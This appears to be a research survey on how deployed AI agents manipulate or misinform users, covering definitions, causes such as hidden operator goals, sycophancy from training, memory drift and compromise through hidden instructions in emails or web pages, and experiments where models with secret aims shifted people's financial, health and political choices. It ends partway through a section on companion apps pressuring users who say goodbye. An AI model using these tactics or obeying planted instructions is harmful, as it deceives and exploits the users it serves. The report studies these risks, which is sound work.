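# Manipulation and misinformation by deployed AI agents, and how a helpful agent can turn against its user

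## What deployed agents, manipulation and misinformation are

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on a vast amount of writing to produce text) that works in a loop, reading, planning, using other software and acting on someone's behalf. People use agents to sort their mail, compare prices, book travel, keep them company and advise them on money or health. These uses give the agent some influence over what its user believes and does. This influence can go wrong when the agent pushes its user by unfair means, passes on falsehoods, or acts for somebody else while appearing to act for the user. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers write about these problems, and they sometimes use the same words in different senses.

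### How an agent works and whom it serves

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical agent into five parts: perception, memory, reasoning (the language model's job), tools and action. The parts form a loop because the result of each action goes back to the model through perception.

For example, a parent might ask the agent that manages their mailbox to deal with anything from the school that has a deadline. The agent fetches the new messages, which is perception. The model reads them alongside the request and makes a plan: find the school's messages, pick out the dates, and put them in the calendar. It checks its memory, a file of notes kept between conversations, and finds that this parent likes reminders two days ahead. It calls the calendar program, which is a tool, and the calendar returns an error because another event already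 fills the slot. The error goes back to the model, which picks a different time and tries again. The agent then writes a three-line summary, which is all the parent reads, because they delegated the job to avoid reading eleven emails.

Nearly everything the model receives in this loop reaches it as text, whoever wrote it: the parent, the mail company, the school, or a stranger who knows the address. Kong and colleagues rate agents above plain language models on every count except security. A chatbot's bad answer stays on the screen, whereas an agent with tools can corrupt a database or operate a machine wrongly. (The rating is their judgement and not a measurement.)

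Four parties have a stake in what this agent does. The user is the parent. The operator is the company that runs the mail service, deployed the agent and wrote its standing instructions, which the parent probably never sees. The developer trained the underlying model and is sometimes the same company as the operator. Everyone else is an outsider, including the school, an advertiser, a thief or another company's agent. The parties' interests are usually compatible, but they diverge when the operator earns money if the parent upgrades to a paid plan, or when an outsider gains if the parent pays a false invoice.

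### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion uses threats or other incentives that a person cannot resist. Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is influence that a person could, at least in theory, resist, and it can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to make a person's decision-making worse or less independent. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that supplies facts to help you make a good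 decision about your health with one that frightens you into a bad decision.

An appeal to emotion is not manipulative in itself, since emotions can be relevant to a good decision. El-Sayed and colleagues do not count a true argument as rational persuasion if it uses jargon the listener cannot follow, which they regard as manipulation in disguise. They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because a fitness coach may cite sound research on exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

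*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps this scheme for its experiments but adds the word "deliberately", so that manipulation means deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason. The added word determines whether some of the cases below count as manipulation.

Coercion leaves a person's ability to reason intact. If the mail agent locked the parent out of the account until they paid, the parent would still be reasoning soundly when they paid. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts influence by awareness and consent. People are persuaded when they know about the influence and meaningfully assent to it, and coerced when they know about it but do not assent. Manipulation requires that they be at least partly unaware of the influence.

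Misinformation and disinformation are kinds of content, not methods of influence. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to mislead people. The same false sentence can be disinformation when a forger writes it and only misinformation when an agent repeats it without intending to mislead.

The idea that manipulation must be hidden comes largely from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses. Influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily find it out. This definition covers a website that quietly adjusts its offers to a visitor's anxieties. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*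 (2018) points out, it fits guilt trips and nagging badly, since a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at the hidden kind. That may be true of some guilt trips, but I doubt anyone would say it of the teenager. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) treats covertness as a proxy for manipulation that is useful but sometimes wrong.

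Two other accounts allow for manipulation that is not hidden. Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account", as the encyclopedia summarises it, holds that a manipulator gets the target to make a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement, though the encyclopedia adds that the part about pressure has yet to prove convincing. Michael Klenk instead puts the fault in the manipulator's attitude. His *(Online) Manipulation* argued that manipulation is careless influence. His *Rethinking Manipulation* later changed "careless" to "indifferent", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators take great pains. Manipulators, on this view, are indifferent to whether their influence shows the target any real reasons. Klenk's example is a person who shares fake news to show which group they belong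 to. That person may not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but they choose what to share without regard to whether it is true.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to make up their own mind, and they hold that all manipulation causes some of it. Outcome harm is any bad result of the changed belief or action. Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm. For example, someone might give a parent good reasons to cook a nutritious meal, and the child might turn out to be allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation doesn't always cause outcome harm, since it may fail or leave its target better off.

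Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm and outcome harm by proxy. Their proxy for process harm is propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. Their proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions then change. They call it persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy because a good argument in the middle of a manipulative conversation can also change a belief.

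The claim that manipulation always harms a person's autonomy is also disputed. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces people's autonomy has to show it by testing. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but wavers, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to keep her to her decision. This doesn't seem to harm her autonomy, though most people would still prefer that the friend had found an honest way, so the tactic may still be wrong to some degree. Counting manipulative tactics in a transcript therefore shows that a model attempted manipulation, but not, by itself, how the attempts affected anyone's autonomy.

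European law sets a higher bar. As Akbulut and colleagues report, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 forbids subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". In a 2023 version of the proposal, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, the ban applies only if the system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, the person then makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others. An agent that nags its user into one needless subscription would probably not meet the last condition.

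Small harms do add up, though. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a platform whose design keeps people scrolling when they want to stop. A user leaves some laundry undone one evening, but may lose years over a lifetime. Akbulut and colleagues set their threshold for harm well below the legal one, partly for this reason and partly because no ethics board would let them do significant harm to volunteers.

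### Whether manipulation needs intent

The 2023 wording of Article 5 refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which suggests that someone must intend to manipulate, but it also covers techniques that only have the effect of distorting behaviour. Nobody quite knows what it would mean for a language model to intend something, so it matters a good deal whether the test is intent or effect.

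Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. A recommender system rewarded for viewing time, for instance, has an incentive to steer people into a long video series, because after six episodes they will feel they have invested too much to stop. A system can have an incentive without intent, because it may never learn to act on the incentive. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about consciousness or moral status and does not reduce the designers' responsibility.

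Their argument for requiring intent is that otherwise accidents count. A system that tries out actions more or less at random during training may once hit on a covert, harmful message that happens to bring in reward. Calling that manipulation seems too loose if the system does not do it consistently. Against requiring intent there is a practical objection: researchers have no agreed way to measure it. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, which Henry Ashton modelled on criminal law, has four conditions:

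- the system had an alternative;
- it can observe whether the result occurs;
- it foresees that its action will cause the result;
- the result benefits it.

Checking the third and fourth would require reading the system's goals and its picture of the world, and in a language model neither is available in a readable form.

A behavioural test may work better, and Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system adapts to keep influencing a person when circumstances change. Suppose a companion app uses guilt to keep people talking, and guilt stops working on one user. If the app switches to flattery and then to cliffhangers, it is fair to say that it is planning, whereas repeating the same guilt-inducing message seems more like habit.

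Even for humans, the requirement of intention may be weaker than it sounds. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who holds that people can manipulate others without being aware of it, if they want a result and are reckless about how they get it. Klenk's notion of indifference is similar. *Manipulation and the AI Act* proposes that courts could look for intention in the designers, the product or the user, or else consider the effects that someone should have foreseen, which is closer to negligence. It notes that this becomes harder as systems act more independently of the people who built them.

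I think researchers can study what happens to users without establishing intent, because they can count tactics and measure changes in belief whether or not the model planned anything. The exception is deception, which requires some form of intent. Under the common definition reported by Carroll and colleagues, a deceiver intends to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, so causing a false belief unintentionally is an error rather than deception. Intent also matters a great deal for blame, and the intentions of an operator or an outsider will usually be easier to establish than those of a model.

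### Four test cases

A customer asks a shop's sales agent about a mattress. The agent truthfully mentions the ten-year guarantee, the price cut and the good reviews, but leaves out that a third of buyers sent the mattress back. Carroll and colleagues note that true statements can mislead, as when someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, and Klenk would object that the agent chose its facts to make the sale, not for their value as reasons. However, customers know that shops praise their own goods and can allow for that. Whether the answer is manipulative therefore depends on how the agent presents itself. It is familiar one-sided persuasion if the agent presents itself as the shop's seller, but manipulation if it presents itself as the customer's neutral adviser, and also deception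 if someone designed it to leave that impression. Experimenters face the same ambiguity. Akbulut and colleagues gave one-sided information even to their control group, so they compare conversation with an AI to slanted reading material and don't include a neutral briefing.

A companion app that says it will miss you is harder to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues count expressions of emotional dependence among the ways a system builds rapport, and they hold that AI systems have no emotions, so the sentence always risks creating a false belief. Yet many users know they are talking to software and enjoy the fiction as they would a novel. The timing seems to me to matter more than the words. "I'll miss you" puts no pressure on the user at the end of a pleasant evening, but in reply to "I want to delete my account" it pressures the user to stay, and if it works, it does so by producing guilt that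 does not fit the situation. Noggle's account covers that case even when the user sees exactly what is going on, while the hidden-influence account covers it only with difficulty, if at all.

In the next example, an agent misreads an old web page and gives a voter the wrong deadline for returning a postal ballot, so the voter misses the election. This is misinformation that causes an outcome harm. It is not disinformation or deception, since neither the agent nor anyone behind it was trying to mislead. The 2024 definition, read literally, still counts it as manipulation, because it covers any output that is likely to shape behaviour, misrepresent information and degrade the quality of a decision. The 2026 version excludes honest mistakes like this one by including the word "deliberately". I think that is the right result, though it brings back the measurement problem that the earlier definition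 avoided.

In the last case, an agent compares prices for its user and accurately reports one that a dishonest seller has falsified. The seller is deceiving the user through the agent. The seller's false price is disinformation, which the agent passes on as misinformation. The agent is still working for the user and doing what the user asked, but with bad data. If the seller's page had instead contained a hidden instruction to recommend the shop, and the agent had obeyed it, the agent would have begun to serve the seller. The user loses the same money either way and may not be able to tell the two cases apart.

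### Four ways an agent comes to act against its user

In this report, an agent's behaviour is adversarial if it works against the user's interests, whether or not anything in the agent intends it. Such behaviour can have quite different causes. Suppose the mail agent falsely tells the parent that their storage plan lapses tonight and that they will lose their photographs unless they renew.

The operator may have instructed the agent to manipulate users. For example, the agent may be following a line in its standing instructions to promote renewals and create urgency. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues include this situation, with a model instructed to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative tactics.

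Training may also have produced the behaviour without anyone asking for it. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Models imitate the text they learn from, and novels and the internet contain plenty of manipulation. Developers also adjust models based on human approval, and people may approve of an answer because it sounds authoritative rather than because it is right. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate, can arise the same way. El-Sayed and colleagues cite work in which larger models agreed with users' wrong answers more than smaller ones did, even in arithmetic.

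The agent may also have drifted without a bad instruction or an attacker. Last spring it noted that the plan would need renewing "soon". A later summary of its notes dropped the date, and a still later one changed "soon" to "now". Kong and colleagues warn that tiny, harmless deviations at each step can add up to an intolerable risk in the final result. Their warning is about several cooperating agents, but a single agent that keeps rereading its own notes seems vulnerable to the same problem.

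Finally, an outsider may have compromised the agent, changing its behavior through something it read, remembered or used so that it serves the outsider. An email with hidden instructions would be enough if the agent mistook them for its user's wishes. Kong and colleagues treat the danger that compromised agents pose to innocent users as a separate category.

The parent sees the same sentence in every case, but each cause needs a different fix. The operator may need to change its instructions, the model may need different training, its memory may need cleaning up, or it may need a defence against whoever sent the email. The causes can also mix. If a mail company keeps retraining its model on whichever messages sold the most renewals, the model may learn to give a false warning. The company told nobody to lie, but it chose the training target, so it is hard to say whether the warning came from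 instruction or from training.

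## How far an assistant with a hidden aim can move people

A line in the company's standing instructions may have caused the mail agent's false warning. Researchers can reproduce that situation fairly easily. They write an instruction that users can't see, let people talk to the model, and compare what people believe or choose before and after. The results vary widely. In one experiment, an assistant with a hidden aim more than doubled the share of purchase decisions that shifted towards a bad product. In another, eight weeks of hidden argument moved political opinion by about one percentage point.

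### A chatbot against a set of cards

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, covering public policy, investment and health in the UK, the US and India. They recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working sites and split them about evenly among three conditions.

People in the control condition used no AI and turned over six information cards that favoured one side of a question. Everyone else talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges, and a hidden instruction gave the model a side to argue for. One version of the instruction also included particular manipulative tactics for the model to use. The other gave the goal but no tactics, and prohibited the model from inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone.

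In the finance studies, participants believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between two invented funds. In the British and American versions, one fund held the world's 500 largest companies and might gain 8% in a good year or lose 2% in a bad one. The other held young technology companies and might gain or lose 25% or more. After the cards or the chat, participants divided the money again. The researchers then offered them a talk with a professional adviser and asked whether they would stake a small real bonus on their plan. In the health studies, people chose between two invented supplements, typically a strong one with side effects and a gentle one that worked slowly, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate.

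The researchers counted people who were neutral or already leaned the model's way as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They counted people who leaned the other way as "flipped" if they crossed the middle.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 435 people in the card group first preferred the fund that their cards argued against. Of these, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds of switching were 0.54. Among the 502 people in the same position who talked to the model told to manipulate, 327 switched and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 3.44. The share who switched was 35% in the card group and 65% in the manipulation group, so people in the second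 group were a little less than twice as likely to switch, not three and a half times as likely.

An odds ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. The brackets below show 95% confidence intervals, and if an interval includes 1, the difference could be due to chance.

| Subject | Outcome | Told goal and tactics | Told goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Belief strengthened | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
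| | Belief flipped | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| | Signed petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| | Committed money | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| | Belief flipped | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| | Asked for an adviser | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| | Committed money | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
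| Health | Belief strengthened | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| | Belief flipped | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| | Asked for an adviser | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| | Committed money | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The models changed people's actions less than their beliefs. In the policy studies, about 15% of people donated after talking to either version of the model, against 12% after reading the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. In finance, 62% staked their bonus after talking to the model told to manipulate, 60% after talking to the model given only the goal, and 52% after reading the cards. But participants staked the bonus on whatever plan they had chosen, so this measures their confidence in the plan more than their obedience to the model.

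The gap between the model told to manipulate and the cards in strengthening beliefs was largest in finance, in large part because the finance cards were weak. After talking to the model, 49% of the people who could strengthen their belief did so in finance, the lowest share of the three subjects, compared with 56% in policy and 59% in health. The cards strengthened beliefs in only 17% of such people in finance, compared with 47% in policy and 58% in health. Akbulut and colleagues accept that stronger cards could explain part of the difference between subjects. They note that the health cards were written as focus group reviews, which may have been more appealing than the stock analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

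The oddest result also comes from health, where a conversation with the goal-only model strengthened the beliefs of 50% of the relevant people, compared with 58% for the cards, which showed invented customer reviews. The difference is only just significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.041). Still, it fits participants' ratings of the model's knowledge, which were 2.8 out of 5 in health, 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. They also found the model more repetitive in health. The researchers suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about medical topics kept it close to the wording of its instructions, which made the conversation dull.

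Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, though the direction of the difference varied. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but committed to an action more often.

### Tactics and success

To measure how often the models used manipulative tactics, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every response in the policy studies for eight of them. The tactics included appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, maligning another group, and raising doubts about the people and institutions around the user. The model told to manipulate used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its responses, and the model given only a goal did so in 8.8%. The researchers give no such rates for finance or health because they had validated the judging model only on policy conversations.

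The rates are approximate even for policy. The judging model was correct about 95% of the time on clear cases but only 57% on deliberately difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult cases, experts agreed only slightly with the judging model, and they agreed with ordinary readers no more than chance would predict.

The model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the goal-only model, but in the policy studies it did not do significantly better on any of the four outcomes. The finance results were similar, except on strengthened beliefs. In the health studies, however, the model told to manipulate clearly did better than the goal-only model on both measures of belief. Nobody counted the tactics in the health conversations, so it's hard to know whether they caused the difference or whether the longer instruction just made the conversation livelier.

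People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move in the direction the model was pushing, while those whose conversations contained maligning or doubt about their surroundings were more likely to. This does not show that guilt backfires, because the model may have turned to guilt when a person was already resisting. The researchers also ran many of these correlations without correcting for the number of tests.

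A developer that screens transcripts for guilt trips and false urgency would far more often catch the model told to manipulate than the model given only a goal, although the two changed about as many people's minds on policy. The goal matters more than the tactics, and it is in the standing instructions, which neither the user nor anyone reading only the conversation can see.

Simulated conversations showed a similar pattern. When another model played the participant, Gemini used the tactics in 64.5% of responses when told to manipulate, 22.3% when given only the goal, and 1.9% when asked simply to help the person decide. The first two rates are about double those with real people, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the drop to 1.9% suggests that most of the manipulation was tied to having a side to argue for.

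### Adding an honest assistant

Talking to a model might change people's minds because the model pushes them, or because asking questions helps them understand an investment better than reading six cards does. Akbulut and colleagues offer the second explanation for some of their finance results. Comparison with the card group can't separate the two explanations. That requires an assistant with no hidden aim.

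*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 233 speakers of Chinese or English to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant worked through three scenarios. In one financial scenario, an imaginary user with a fixed budget wanted a fitness tracker and had four unnamed products to choose from. One suited the user. The others were a probable scam available only by pre-order, an expensive model with needless features, and a cheap one whose subscription would eventually exceed the budget. The emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with a close friend, offered one constructive way to cope and three harmful ones: withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

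Participants rated every option out of ten, talked to their agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral agent tried to serve the user. The manipulative agent had a secret target among the harmful options and earned 100 points if the user chose it, 50 if the user chose another harmful option, and none if the user chose the good one. The third agent had the same aim and scoring, plus a list of eleven psychological tactics such as flattery, false urgency and invented evidence.

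With the neutral agent, 28.3% of financial decisions shifted to a harmful option. With the manipulative agent it was 61.4%, and with the agent that also had the list of tactics, 59.6%. (The abstract gives slightly different figures for the first two, which do not match the results table.) In the emotional scenarios the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. The paper expresses these gaps as Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two proportions:

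h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The four comparisons with the neutral agent gave effect sizes between 0.64 and 0.68. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The neutral agent moved 31.7% of financial decisions towards the best option, compared with only about 5% for the manipulative agents. Some of the harm from a manipulative assistant is therefore that the user doesn't get advice they needed. A comparison with cards would not show this part of the harm.

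Even with an honest agent, harmful shifts occurred in more than a quarter of financial decisions. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the underlying model may be responsible. The scoring probably contributed too, because it counted a switch from one bad product to another as harmful, and people rating four unnamed trackers for the first time are likely to change their minds.

The sample is small, with about 40 people for each agent in each domain. The main tests also treat one person's three decisions as if they came from three people, which makes the results look more precise than they are. But a further analysis that allowed for differences between individuals found the same large effect. That analysis also included 27 other factors in each domain, such as age, personality and trust in AI. One in each domain was statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would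 produce, so the trial offers little help in predicting who is vulnerable.

Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference to people's decisions. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. This somewhat overstates what their trial shows, because even the agent without the list received a profile of the user's personality and was told to consider the user's vulnerabilities. The goal-only condition in the Google DeepMind experiments is a cleaner test, and its results outside health support their conclusion.

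Few participants seem to have suspected anything. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of those who had the manipulative agent called it helpful, and 13.2% mentioned an ulterior motive without being asked. Among those whose agent had the list of tactics, 28.9% mentioned one. The tactics may have made the agent easier to notice without making it more effective, though the difference between 13.2% and 28.9% could easily be chance.

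### Facts and their accuracy

If guilt and urgency add so little, something else must be changing people's minds. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues looked for it in a 2025 study with the UK government's AI Security Institute. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed several hundred political issues with 19 models. Their attitudes moved around 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. Depending on the model, a conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message.

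Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training in persuasion and an instruction to pack answers with information each mattered more than size. Tailoring the argument to a person's views and demographics did very little, which is surprising given how much public worry about AI persuasion has centred on personal data. Experiments on voters in the US, Canada and Poland had similar results. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), bots that researchers had told not to use facts were far less persuasive.

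The bots' factual claims weren't always true, which makes their reliance on facts less reassuring. The bots that supplied the densest information also made the most inaccurate claims, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Most of the claims that researchers checked in the voter experiments were accurate, but bots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones. David Rand, a senior author on both studies, told Vanguard that the models were probably repeating patterns in their training data. Truth does not seem to be necessary for persuasion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for truth when models argued for or against conspiracy theories.

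A person can weigh a fact only if they have some way of checking it. Someone who receives a dozen specific claims in a few minutes will check perhaps one or two and take the rest on trust. Influencing people with many specific claims looks like rational persuasion and partly is, but a model with a hidden aim can choose which claims to make, and some of them will be wrong. The eight tactics described earlier include false promises and exaggerated dangers but not false statements of fact in general, so a model could mislead someone with a wrong statistic about a supplement and still be scored as using none of them. The weak link between tactics and success may partly reflect which tactics the researchers counted.

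Hackenburg and colleagues later compared AI with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In four experiments, participants held a typed conversation with either a model or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. According to Tadepalli's summary of the results in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), which covers nearly 20,000 conversations, the models moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The models also raised more real money for charity than the humans did.

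The format probably suited the models. The human persuaders could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, so they had to write each message on the spot, whereas a model can produce a paragraph of figures in seconds. Canvassers also normally work by voice or in person. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model, which improves the comparison by removing any special trust or distrust of machines. But these experiments measure persuasive skill in conversations where both parties are already arguing about an issue, and an assistant with a hidden political aim would rarely have such a conversation.

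### Eight weeks of stealth

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that he had built to argue against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

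The eight weeks of stealth shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely attitudes spread around the average. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the smaller shift moves someone in the middle past about 1 in 100 people, and the larger shift moves them past about 14 in 100. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 percentage point for the stealth condition and 21 for the open conversation.

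The stealth effect may be zero. With about a thousand people in each group, sampling error would be around 0.04 before any statistical adjustment, so the measured 0.034 is no larger than the expected noise. By the same rough calculation, the true effect could be as large as about 0.12, which is still only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

The comparison could favour open persuasion if the researcher measured attitudes soon after the conversation, because such effects fade. In Rand's follow-ups, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the US. But even a third of 0.36 is 0.12, still more than three times the stealth effect.

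The experiment does not show that stealth is harmless in general, because the overall effect depends on both how often the policy came up and how far each mention moved the user. Someone who spends eight weeks asking about recipes and spreadsheets gives the chatbot almost no chance to raise the policy. The overall effect is the relevant figure for a company that wants to shift political opinion through a general-purpose assistant, and such a company would find it discouraging. But it doesn't measure how a person would respond to a slanted answer after asking about the policy directly.

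Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, similarly observe that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under "enforced exposure", where participants have to take part in the conversation. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), Rand himself said that the bots in his voter experiments work only if people engage with them.

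### Who brings up the subject

Getting people to engage seems to be the main obstacle for political campaigns. According to Simon, getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli reports that campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats in key races. One campaign sent AI text messages and got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. The polling result is weak evidence, because so many other things can affect an election, but the reply rate is harder to dismiss.

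Users often raise a subject themselves, for example by asking which fitness tracker to buy, so an assistant doesn't have to steer the conversation towards it. In the shopping and investment experiments, the user knows the subject and wants advice, and only the assistant's aim is hidden. Kalla's stealth condition hid the aim and also left it to chance whether the subject came up, while his open conversation was open about both the aim and the subject. The contrast between 0.034 and 0.36 therefore doesn't settle what would happen when a user asks for advice and gets a biased answer.

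A writing experiment with 2,500 people, reported in UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, comes closer. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with help from an AI whose suggestions favoured one side. Their views shifted towards the AI's position, and shifted further than when they read similar suggestions as static text. Warning them about the bias, before or after the task, did not help. These were political opinions, like those in the eight-week trial, and the AI shifted them without a debate. But the researchers chose the topic, so participants could not avoid it.

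How firmly people hold a view probably also matters. Most people have encountered economic policies before, and their friends, newspapers and party reinforce the views they already hold. The researchers invented the Future Innovation Fund, so nobody had a prior opinion about it. An assistant may influence a choice between two unfamiliar products much more easily than a political opinion, and people tend to ask assistants about unfamiliar products.

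Several features of the experiments would make their effects larger than a real assistant's. Sabour and colleagues had people choose for an imaginary user with imaginary money. Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window, because a quick search would have revealed that some organisations in the study did not exist. A real investor can do that search, ask a relative, or wait until the morning. Both studies also measured results right after a single session, so they cannot show whether people would have returned the tracker or moved their money back a week later.

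Other features of these studies may lead them to understate an assistant's influence. Participants had no history with the assistant, and someone who has relied on one for a year may check its advice less. The researchers also avoided the people and situations most likely to produce serious harm. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, and Akbulut and colleagues left companionship and romance to future work. The eight-week trial covered one economic policy, so it provides little evidence about assistants that apply emotional pressure, as companion apps sometimes do.

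Experimenting on people without their knowledge or consent avoids the artificial setting but creates ethical problems. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the surviving comments from one such experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Users and moderators objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling of users without consent. Reddit banned the accounts, and the draft paper disappeared from public view. The comments show which tactics the accounts used, but analysing them can't establish how far the accounts changed anyone's mind.

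A better test for assistants would give consenting users an ordinary shopping agent for several months, hide a preference for one supplier in some of the agents' instructions, and compare what people bought with their own money. An ethics board would probably allow this only for small purchases, which people are least likely to check, so the results might not apply to a pension or a mortgage.

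## How agents work on users' emotions

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.ai and Chai offer people an agent to talk to for friendship, romance or comfort. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their operators gain when users stay longer. People in the shopping and investment experiments used an assistant once, for advice, whereas companion users may talk to theirs every night, and many grow fond of it.

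Emotional influence usually takes three steps. The user writes something that reveals a mood or an intention, such as "nobody at work talks to me" or "I should get some sleep". The model replies in a way that fits the mood, by sympathising, agreeing or protesting that it's still early. The user then feels closer to the agent, or relieved, and stays longer, confides more or follows its suggestion. The model doesn't need to feel anything to do this, because it can respond to the mood in the user's text. Like other appeals to emotion, the reply becomes manipulative when it works by producing guilt, curiosity or certainty that the facts don't support.

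### Saying goodbye to a companion

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to software. Across three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell such as "gtg" or "talk to you later", and the share passed half among some of the longest conversations. They found these farewells by searching for 60 common phrases, which an app could do just as easily.

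They then held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the user's side of four exchanges of small talk, followed by a goodbye that the researchers picked at random from a list. The abstract nonetheless calls these conversations "real farewells". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. They agreed almost perfectly, though they had worked out the categories themselves from the same replies.

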